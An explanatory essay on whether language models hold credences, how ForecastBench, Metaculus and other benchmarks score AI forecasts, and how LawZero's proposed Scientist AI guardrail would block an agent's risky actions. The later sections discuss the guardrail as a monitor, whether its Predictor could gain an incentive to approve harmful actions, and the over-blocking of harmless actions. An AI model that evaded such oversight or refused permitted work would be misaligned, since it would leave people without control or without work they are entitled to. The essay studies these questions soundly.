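Whether models have credences now depends mainly on what one means by the word. For an interpretationist, the most capable models have them, at least in these three domains. A mentalist can accept every result and still ask whether any internal state causes both the number and the decision. Even if a model's behaviour is predictable, the model may be unable to report what drives it. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between options such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted new ones 80% of the time.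 But the language models named the same most important attribute as the statistical model in only 61% of cases. Some of the mismatches may be the statistical model's errors, since it only reconstructs what drives the choices.

Researchers have looked for the internal state with probes, small programs trained to tell true sentences from false ones using only a network's activations, the numbers it computes along the way. Herrmann and Levinstein showed how easily a probe can pick up something other than truth. One set of probes was right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but only 40% to 60% of the time when the researchers added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". In another study, from 2023, the pattern of activations that marked a true sentence differed between positive and negative statements about cities. The researchers in that study also altered the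 activations to see whether the model's own true-or-false judgements got worse, which is a way to test the criterion of use. Even a probe that worked would show only that the network tracks truth, which, as Keeling and Street point out, falls short of showing that it stores a degree of confidence in each proposition.

### The weights, the persona or the single run

If there is a credence, something must also hold it. Philosophers have proposed the network's trained parameters, or weights, which all conversations share; the persona the model adopts, such as the helpful assistant; and the single run on a particular text. A model asked to speak as a loyal minister might give the government a 5% chance of falling, and it would be odd to count that as a belief held in every conversation that uses the same weights.

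Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning it writes in a single run. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the answers to a given case. In another experiment, they used a model's stated probabilities to predict its decisions, and its decisions to predict its stated probabilities. The two answers followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. The same reasoning generally gave better predictions, sometimes by a wide margin, but different reasoning still gave useful ones.

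So some of what looks like belief is already in the weights, and some of it forms during the run. The model's average stated probability of 66% for the government could come from runs where it argues that the coalition will break and states 75%, and runs where it argues that the coalition will hold and states 45%, even if it never states 66%. The 66% might be the credence of the weights, if they have one, but in a run where the model has reasoned its way to 45%, it will probably act on 45%. Pal and colleagues raise the further possibility that there is no fixed inner confidence behind such numbers.

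The best place to ask a model why it took a particular action is the run in which it acted. In a fresh conversation, the same model may follow the other line of argument and give a probability that had nothing to do with the decision.

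## ForecastBench: what a record over many events says about one event

A model can act consistently on its 70% chance that the government will fall and still be a poor forecaster. The usual check is to collect many of its forecasts and compare them with the outcomes. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this for AI systems and compares them with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional results in earlier forecasting tournaments.

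### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

Every ForecastBench question concerns an event that hasn't happened yet, so no model can have learned the answer in training. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and data such as share prices and economic statistics. According to Epoch AI, the system collects new questions and outcomes every night, so scores keep changing as events resolve.

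The superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, and today's AI systems have answered different ones. A plain Brier score would favour whoever had the easier questions, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who gave 90% has a squared error of 0.01, so their adjusted score is −0.03. Any adjusted score below zero beats the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

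The leaderboard converts the result to a scale on which always answering 50% earns about 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. If *A* is a forecaster's average adjusted score on market questions and *C* is the average difficulty of all resolved market questions, then

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\left(1 - \sqrt{A + C}\right)$$

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) reconstructed the superforecasters' score from the published code and data. On the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market, so *A* is −0.0173. With *C* at 0.0769, their index is 75.6. The same forecasts had an index of 80.3 in April. By August, *C* had risen by 37% because the pool of resolved questions had become harder, so index values are comparable only if they are calculated on the same date.

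### Superforecasters and professionals

In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the best AI systems trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points. They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

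The institute tested whether the gap between each leading system and the superforecasters could be due to chance. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system (from a company called Cassi), 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it either, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference. Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and in August it led them by 76.6 to 75.6. On a preliminary leaderboard covering only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

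The institute added that its comparison relies on an extrapolation from the 2024 forecasts, which becomes less reliable over time, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, thought these caveats didn't go far enough. Its *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, with little chance to update their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. It also objected that some market questions were really dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can settle.

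The institute had already acknowledged that its human data was old and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. No results from that round appear to be public as of early December.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, provides a more current comparison because it recruits human forecasters for each tournament. In spring 2026, Metaculus gave ten professionals three days for each of 99 questions. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them, which meets part of Good Judgment's objection. Bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The opposing team consisted of the ten bots with the best results on other questions, so a bot could not earn its place by being lucky on the 99. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

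$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}$$

The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. If the professionals gave 70% to what happened, the average corresponds to the bots giving it 69.1%, and the interval corresponds to a range from 66.7% to 71.7%.

The newest results, in Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), are even closer. The bots averaged −0.26, up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and the remaining difference could easily be chance (p = 0.935). But four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in late August in another Metaculus tournament, which was open to both people and bots.

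The best AI systems are therefore probably about as accurate as very good human forecasters, at least on questions that resolve within months. The Metaculus results are better evidence of this than the ForecastBench comparison, because people and bots answered the same questions at about the same time.

### Splitting the Brier score

A good average score can come from giving accurate percentages, from telling likely events apart from unlikely ones, or from having easy questions. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these in 1973. Group the forecasts by stated probability. Let group *k* contain $n_k$ forecasts of $f_k$, let $\bar o_k$ be the share of its events that happened, and let $\bar o$ be the share for all *N* events. Then

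$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k-\bar o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar o_k-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the groups differ in how often their events happened, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the events and is greatest when half of them happen.

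Suppose 40 of 100 shaky governments fall. One forecaster gives each government a 40% chance of falling. Another gives 50 of them a 70% chance, and 35 of those fall. It gives the other 50 a 10% chance, and five of those fall. A third forecaster sorts the governments into the same two groups but exaggerates, giving the first group a 90% chance instead of 70%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
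|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first two are both perfectly calibrated, but only the second shows which governments are at greater risk. The exaggerator is miscalibrated but still much more useful than the first. Anyone who knew the exaggerator's record could read each 90% as 70%.

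*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, the September 2026 study of Polymarket questions, applies this split to Claude Opus. The study gave models only the question, with no search results or market price. On events after the training cutoff, Opus had a reliability of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215, for a Brier score of 0.193. A reliability of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between stated probabilities and frequencies. Eliminating that gap would lower the score only to 0.181. Low resolution was the bigger weakness, since it offset only 16% of the uncertainty. On earlier events, which the model might have read about, resolution was higher, at 0.048, but calibration was worse.

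Forecasters also ranked differently on calibration than on accuracy in Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on the prediction market Kalshi. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave models news and current market prices for 1,367 events, 76% of them in sports. Llama-4-Scout had a lower calibration error than the market, 0.060 against 0.069, but a worse Brier score, 0.219 against 0.187. The market was probably better at separating likely events from unlikely ones. GPT-5 was clearly better calibrated than the market, with a calibration error of 0.042, but only about as accurate, with a Brier score of 0.184.

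A third set of figures shows much worse calibration, though probably in part because of a scoring mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* uses its benchmark, KalshiBench, to test five models on 300 Kalshi questions without market prices. It reports a calibration error of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.395 for GPT-5.2. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but wrote a number below 50 only once. It was probably giving its confidence in its own answer, which the scoring treated as the probability of "yes". If so, it was about 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time, which makes it overconfident by about 15 points rather than 40.

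### One government among many

Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives a government a 70% chance of falling. The forecaster's record doesn't show that 70% was the right figure for that government.

In the example, 35 of the 50 governments that received 70% fell. Suppose that in 30 of those 50, a coalition partner had secretly decided to leave, and that 27 of the 30 fell, compared with eight of the other 20. A forecaster who knew about the partners would have given 90% to the 30 and 40% to the 20. If our government is one of the 30, it gets 90% from this forecaster, 70% from the one in the example, and 40% from one who gives all 100 governments the same figure. All three are perfectly calibrated. Their Brier scores over the 100 governments are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.24, which is a good reason to prefer the 90%. But someone who knew still more could divide the 30 governments again and give ours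 a different figure.

Actual records are also too small to show exactly how often events given a 70% probability happen. In KalshiBench, Claude Opus 4.5 gave probabilities between 60% and 70% to 29 events, and 72% of them happened. It gave probabilities between 70% and 80% to 24 events, and only 54% of those happened. A 70% forecast falls on the border between these two groups. The standard errors are about 8 and 10 percentage points, so chance could explain why the events given higher probabilities happened less often, as well as much of the apparent miscalibration.

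A user must also choose which record to use. KalshiBench has separate categories for politics, where 53% of the questions resolved "yes", and elections, where 21% did. The government question could belong to either, which is the reference class problem again. Accuracy also varies by category. In the Polymarket study, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.192 overall, 0.129 on weather and 0.229 on geopolitics. The geopolitics score comes from only 34 questions, and the older Opus 4.1 did better on them, scoring 0.102. A record limited to the right kind of question may therefore be too small to provide much evidence of a model's accuracy.

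A single success is almost no evidence that one forecaster is better than another. Good Judgment points out that before the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, its superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. The Fed cut rates. If the market's figure was 92%, the cut was only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast as under the market's.

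Failures can be more informative, but this also depends on which forecasts they are grouped with. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI has since solved one of these famous open problems in mathematics. Events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen, so this alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. But Alexander (2026) cites it in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as one of many cases in which people and AI systems underestimated AI progress. Grouped with those cases, the low figure looks like part of a persistent error, whereas it would hardly affect the average over thousands of forecasts about sport and share prices.

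### When the prompt contains the price

ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price with each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due, so a model can get a respectable score by repeating that price. The ForecastBench team found that GPT-4.5 came close to doing this, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

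Dominus analyzed 423,396 forecasts to see how many forecasters improve on the price. The headline result is that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none demonstrably beat it. The method doesn't quite support a comparison with the price they saw, because Dominus tested the adjusted scores, in which zero stands for the price on the due date, not the older price in the prompt. The later price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on the questions where both are known. A program that copied the price in the prompt would therefore average 0.0076 worse than zero, and might be counted among the 442 entries that did significantly worse.

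The later price is a fair standard for systems that can look up live prices, which is the reason the institute gave Dominus for using it. It is too strict for a model that sees only the prompt, which is better compared with the index it would earn by copying the older price given there. Dominus puts that index at 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries score at or below it. This count ignores chance, but it supports a milder version of the claim, that most entries add nothing to the price in the prompt.

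The two entries at the centre of the parity debate do seem to add information beyond the price. Cassi's system beat even the later price by 0.0220 Brier points (p = 0.004), and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173 (p = 0.017). Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests run. Dominus argues that the two results don't need this correction because other people had singled out these entries beforehand. That argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who are included as the human standard, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored so well on largely the same questions.

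The institute tests the price's effect more directly by running the benchmark's own models twice on identical questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. The median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price it was 68.1, still below the score from copying the price. These models' scores on market questions therefore largely reflect the price.

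That conclusion doesn't extend to every system. The institute's models lack the search tools that many outside entries have. The Metaculus bots nearly matched the professionals without seeing their forecasts, though a bot with web access could have found a market price elsewhere. Cassi's system makes its own forecast first. If that forecast differs greatly from the market's, a language model reviews it and may adjust it. Bastani and colleagues report that this review improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

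The superforecasters saw prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." That 36% can be the forecaster's sincere credence even though it came from the market. Adopting an expert's probability is often sensible, and a market with a good record can serve as an expert. But a market price is the level at which buying and selling balance. If some traders believe 20% and others 60%, the price may settle at 36% even though no one has that credence.

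When a prompt includes a market price of 36% and the model answers 36%, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model weighed the evidence or repeated the price. An experimenter could test this by changing the price to 56% and leaving the news in the prompt the same. A forecaster who weighs the price against other evidence should usually move part of the way. A model whose answer rises by the full 20 points is repeating the market price. Its answer may still be the best available estimate, but the user could have read it directly from the market.

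This matters most if nobody is trading on our government. The relevant record for judging the model's 70% is then the one it earned without market prices in its prompts, because a record earned with them is weak evidence about a forecast made without them.

### Training on outcomes

Developers can also use forecast scores to train the model. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, explains why this is harder than training on mathematics. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the right answer is 1/6. But if the die does show a six, a model that said 100% gets a higher reward than one that said 1/6. A proper scoring rule favours 1/6 only on average over many rolls.

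Levy measured how much this noise matters, using school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. In one version, training rewarded a small Qwen model for getting close to the answer. In a second, a program treated an answer of 60 as a 60% chance, randomly drew "yes" or "no" with that probability, and rewarded the model only for getting close to the result. A third rewarded only the correct format. Levy ran the second version twice with different random draws. One run's results were closer to those from training on the true answers, while the other's were closer to those from training on format alone.

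For real events, Levy's most successful approach trained the model on market prices instead of outcomes. The training questions came from the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no markets on Polymarket, and the reward depended on how close the model's probability was to the current price. After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters predicted those prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model. This shows that it learned to agree with the market, but whether it also became better at predicting the events depends on how accurate the prices were.

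Noise may not be the only problem with outcomes. Levy used a training method called group relative policy optimization, which samples several answers to the same question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. If answer *i* gets reward $r_i$, the strength of the adjustment is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation can undo the benefit of a proper scoring rule. Suppose half of the sampled answers to the die question are 1/6 and half are 10%, and the reward is the negative squared error.

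| Result | Chance | Reward for 1/6 | Reward for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 1/6 | −0.694 | −0.810 |
| Not a six | 5/6 | −0.028 | −0.010 |
| Average | – | −0.139 | −0.143 |

On average, 1/6 scores higher than 10%. Its advantage is large when the die shows a six, which makes up for the many rolls on which it does slightly worse. But the division makes every advantage the same size. Whichever answer does better on a given roll gets +1 and the other gets −1, so the answer 1/6 averages 1/6 − 5/6 = −2/3, and training strengthens the 10% answer. In general, this pushes forecasts below 50% towards 0 and those above 50% towards 100%. A market price doesn't cause this problem because it stays the same for every answer, and the closest answer always scores best. That may be partly why prices worked better for Levy. Leaving out the division would also avoid the problem.

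Other work has trained models on the outcomes themselves, as *Narrow Decision Models* does through its reward. The Polymarket study cites a 2025 experiment of this kind that narrowed but did not close the gap to superforecasters. In July 2026, three systems from the company Torchcast led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard on dataset questions. They combine commercial models with ones Torchcast trained, but the method is proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how much the training contributed.

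Training of this kind can succeed without making the stated number a better report of the model's credence. A proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report its credence because the forecaster uses that credence to work out which number will score best. Training adjusts the network according to what happened, whether or not the model makes any such calculation.

Suppose a model has a credence of 90% in each event of a certain kind, acts accordingly, and writes 90%. If only 70% of these events happen, training will push the written number towards 70%, because that lowers the Brier score. Training might lower the credence, in which case the model will also act differently. Or it might change only how the network turns its credence into a number, much as a user learns to read the exaggerator's 90% as 70%. The Brier score would improve by the same amount either way.

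Bets like those in Smolin and Wilder's experiment could distinguish the two. An experimenter could offer the trained model a bet that wins 1 point if the event happens and loses 4 if it doesn't, which is worth accepting only if the event's probability is above 80%. If the model writes 70% and still accepts, training has made the model a better predictor of events but its stated probabilities worse at predicting what it will do.

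## Scientist AI: a probability of harm as a condition for acting

A system that blocks dangerous actions needs probabilities that predict events, whether or not they also predict what the model will do. LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, wants to build such a system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out LawZero's central proposal, Scientist AI. This system would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, rather than pursue goals. One of its uses would be as a guardrail that estimates the probability of various harms from an AI agent's proposed action and allows the action only if the risk is acceptable. Many such actions happen only once, like the fall of our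 government, but here the guardrail has to act on its estimate before there is any outcome.

### From a proposed action to a decision

Suppose an agent proposes to install a software patch on a hospital's server. The Predictor, a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, would estimate the probability of harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would learn. Before training, a program rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. The program records a measurement as a fact, but it records a vendor's assurance as "the vendor said on 3 May that the patch is safe". The Predictor then treats the patch's safety as an unknown that might explain what the vendor said. This is meant to prevent the error of the base model that continued the columnists' articles, because the Predictor would treat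 a column as evidence about the coalition and not as a text to imitate.

The Predictor can answer directly or with help from an Explainer, a model that proposes relevant unknowns, such as whether the hospital's backups work. The Predictor gives each a probability, and the system averages over them. By the law of total probability, both methods should give the same answer.

The guardrail compares the probability of a harm *H* if the system goes ahead with the probability if it holds back. In log-odds, the increase is

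$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P(H\mid\text{go ahead})}{1-P(H\mid\text{go ahead})} - \ln\frac{P(H\mid\text{hold back})}{1-P(H\mid\text{hold back})}$$

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the guardrail blocks the action. The formal analysis covers the release of predictions, where blocking an action means saying nothing. Bengio and colleagues note that when the actions are an agent's, the system also needs a safe default, since doing nothing can be dangerous. For example, a server left unpatched may be open to attack.

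A threshold in log-odds limits the relative increase in risk, which can differ sharply from the absolute increase. The table compares a threshold of 1 with a rule that the action may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the probability of harm.

| Harm if blocked | Harm if allowed | Δ | Threshold of 1 | At most 1 in 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 2.30 | Block | Allow |
| 10% | 20% | 0.81 | Allow | Block |

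The two rules disagree in both cases. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, an earlier paper by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), limits the probability of harm itself. The examples below do the same, with a limit of 1 in 1,000.

### What the probability means

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior $P_0$ over possible causal models of the world, which favours models with short descriptions, and conditions it on the data $D_n$:

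$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

Bengio and colleagues distinguish this posterior from the true probabilities, which nobody knows. They call the Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the kinds of model it considers, but not on the consequences of giving those answers. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are poor.

The probability of harm is therefore the degree of belief that an ideal reasoner would have, given a specified prior and specified data. The prior and the data together determine this probability, which partly answers Hájek's complaint that coherence alone permits any number. But someone has to choose the prior, and when a harm is rare, that choice can decide whether an action goes ahead.

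Suppose 600 similar patches have caused no harm. A reasoner who starts by treating every possible harm rate as equally likely gives the next patch a 1 in 602 chance of causing harm, or 0.17%. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, the chance is 0.5 in 601, or 0.08%. If the threshold for blocking a patch lies between these two figures, the first reasoner blocks it and the second allows it, although both are coherent and have the same records. After 10,000 harmless patches, both would allow it.

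### The average theory and the cautious one

The 2024 paper deals with a related problem, which is that an average can hide a dangerous possibility. Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. If the correct member is in a minority, the committee's average can badly understate the danger. The cautious approach is to use the highest probability of harm from any theory that is still plausible. Here are three invented theories about the patch:

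| Theory | Probability of the theory | Harm if the patch goes in |
|---|---|---|
| It is routine | 90% | 0.01% |
| It slows the server | 8% | 0.2% |
| It disables the backups | 2% | 3% |

The average probability of harm is 0.085%, just within the limit. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories above it. (This α is unrelated to the earlier threshold.) With α at 5%, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and blocks the patch, because the highest probability of harm under either is 0.2%, which is over the limit. With α at 1%, it also keeps the theory about the backups, and the highest probability of harm rises to 3%.

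Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the cautious figure will never be lower than the true probability of harm. The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those considered, and it may require a very small α. If the true theory had a prior probability of one in a million, 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00000005, so the guardrail's calculation would have to include some extremely improbable theories.

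One test of this guardrail used a simple game. An agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent had to infer from its rewards which of 1,024 possible rules determined the average rewards. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. With values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average.

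Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. If every action carries exactly that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per action, the chance is 2.5% over 25 actions but 63% over 1,000. The 2026 design therefore also limits the total risk from everything the system does. How to divide that total among individual actions is an open problem.

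### The argument over the Predictor's safety

A guardrail is of little use if it has an incentive to approve harmful actions. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor is unlikely to have one, because its training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the product of two quantities: the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised networks with about the same training loss, and the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share.

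They expect both to be small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm requires a guardrail to misjudge 100 replies from a mental-health chatbot to each of 100 users. If 1% of networks made each error and the errors were independent, only one network in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues offer that figure only as an illustration, and it is unreliable because errors often share a cause. If one network in 1,000 can't recognise gradual manipulation at all, then one in 1,000 could make all 10,000 errors. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but neither of its two quantities can be calculated directly in practice. The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or harms that a single wrong answer could cause, such as a bad patch on a hospital server.

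Supporters see the Predictor as one safeguard among several. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends supplementing the Predictor's estimates with partly independent controls. Bengio makes the stronger claim in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that people could trust such a system when it expresses high confidence, because it might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the argument covers only the Predictor on its own. Anyone could connect the Predictor to software that pursues goals, and preventing that is a matter of governance. The 2026 paper accepts that the combined system may be an agent, and leaves the safety of such systems to future work. In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter argues that a powerful enough generator of hypotheses will probably form some about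 itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could work like goals. The theorem is a partial reply, since such errors would have to line up across many questions to cause the harms it covers, but nobody has measured how often they would.

The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

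### One harm in a thousand

Even a guardrail with no harmful goals can fail if its probabilities are too coarse. A model that states only whole percentages must report any risk below 1% as either 0% or 1%. With a limit of 0.1%, the guardrail allows actions rated 0% and blocks those rated 1%. If the model rounds correctly, the effective limit is 0.5%, five times the intended one. An action with a 0.4% chance of harm passes, and a thousand such actions would cause about four harms on average, when the intended limit allows at most one.

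The Predictor would express each probability as a binary number of fixed length. With 10 binary digits, the smallest step is 1/1,024, which is nearly as large as the limit itself. With 20 digits, the smallest step is about one in a million, but the extra digits help only if the Predictor can distinguish between risks that small.

An ordinary forecasting record is a poor test of whether a system estimates the probability of rare harms accurately. If events have a 0.4% chance, forecasting 0% instead of 0.4% adds only 0.000016 (0.004²) to the average Brier score. The gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters in January 2026 was about a thousand times as large. A system could therefore match superforecasters on ForecastBench and still be wrong by a factor of ten about rare harms.

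The direct test is to count harms. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out rates of 1 in 1,000 or more at 95% confidence, we need

$$0.999^n \le 0.05$$
$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

So it takes about 3,000 cases without a single harm. If one of the cases did cause harm, it would take about 4,700.

Those cases must also belong to the same group as the new action. If 2,900 of the patches went to test machines and only 100 to live hospital servers, the 3,000 harmless cases support a rate below 0.1% for that mixture, but the 100 hospital cases alone rule out only rates above about 3%. This is John Smith's problem again, but here a poor choice of class can let a dangerous action through. People would most want a warning about a new kind of action, which may have no earlier cases.

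Blocking actions also removes some of the evidence. If the guardrail gives each of 50 patches a 2% chance of causing harm and blocks them all, nobody learns whether the right figure was 2% or 0.02%. The outcomes of the patches it allowed can show that it was too lenient, but not that it was too strict. Letting through a random sample of blocked actions would provide the missing data. That might be acceptable when the possible harm is a brief outage, but not when people could die. Testing the patches on a copy of the server is safer, provided the copy fails in the same ways as the original. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless.

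### If the action goes ahead

The guardrail needs the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, which is a conditional forecast. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasts. Experts at the institute think AI systems have gradually improved at conditional questions but are still worse than top superforecasters. They expect better measurements within a few months.

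A conditional forecast can be good without showing what the condition would cause. Alexander's example is whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. A voter wants to know what effect a Democratic victory would have, but the Democrats might win because the economy is already bad. In that case the answer is yes even if their victory does no damage.

Records of past actions have the same flaw. Suppose half of all proposed patches are for minor systems, where 0.02% cause harm, and half are for core systems, where 0.8% do. Human operators have approved all of the minor patches but only one in 20 of the core ones. Among the patches they installed, 0.057% caused harm, which is within the limit. If an agent installed every proposed patch, 0.41% would cause harm. The recorded rate is low because the operators rejected most core patches, so it would no longer hold once the guardrail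 replaced them.

Potash included a small test of this distinction, using tables of batteries that technicians had charged slowly or fast. In one table, slow charging was more common among batteries from the older production line, which kept their capacity better when charged slowly. The question was how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%, the rate among batteries that had in fact been charged slowly, but the correct answer was 60.5%. GLM 5.3 made the same mistake about fast charging. These were the only two such errors in 70 answers from seven models, so current models usually get this right when the prompt supplies the counts and names the factor that matters, though real records may contain neither.

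One remedy is to list the relevant factors and ask about each combination of them. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, and Alexander notes that asking people about all of them would be absurd, but asking an AI system would be easy. This works only if the list includes the factors that matter. To measure how well AI systems make causal forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times, which a hospital can't do with its server.

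### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change the event it is about. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, points out that people often make predictions in order to shape the future. But a forecaster with no such aim can have the same effect. A bank might have a 5% chance of failing if a trusted forecaster says 5%, and a 90% chance if the forecaster says 90% and depositors rush to withdraw their money. Both forecasts would be correct once published. The 2026 paper requires a published forecast *q* to satisfy

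$$q = P(\text{event} \mid \text{the system publishes } q)$$

Here both 5% and 90% do. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to the software around the Predictor. That software must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast that leads to less harm. That rule seems right for the bank, but a system that follows it influences the outcome as well as predicting it.

Sometimes no forecast is correct once published. Suppose the hospital calls in extra staff whenever the stated risk of an outage is 1% or more, and the extra staff reduce the risk from 3% to 0.2%. Any forecast of 1% or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. The 2026 design would publish the forecast closest to the risk that results from publishing it. Measured in percentage points, that forecast is 1%, although the resulting risk is 0.2%.

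The 2025 paper suggests making predictions as if the AI system did not exist or had no effect on the world. The forecast would then be 3%, which is what the hospital needs to know when deciding whether to call in staff. But if the staff do their job, an outage will follow only 0.2% of the 3% forecasts, and the forecaster will appear to exaggerate the risk fifteenfold. To score the forecaster fairly, the hospital would need outcomes from days when nobody acted on the warning.

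### Stated probability as a harm limit

A company that wants such a guardrail today could ask any ordinary language model for the probability of harm, without needing access to the model's internals. Asking for "1 in how many" instead of a percentage avoids the problem of whole numbers, but the model may tend to give round figures such as 1 in 1,000, which is the limit itself. The wording of the prompt could affect whether the model answers 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, so the company would have to fix the wording in advance and test it on similar actions.

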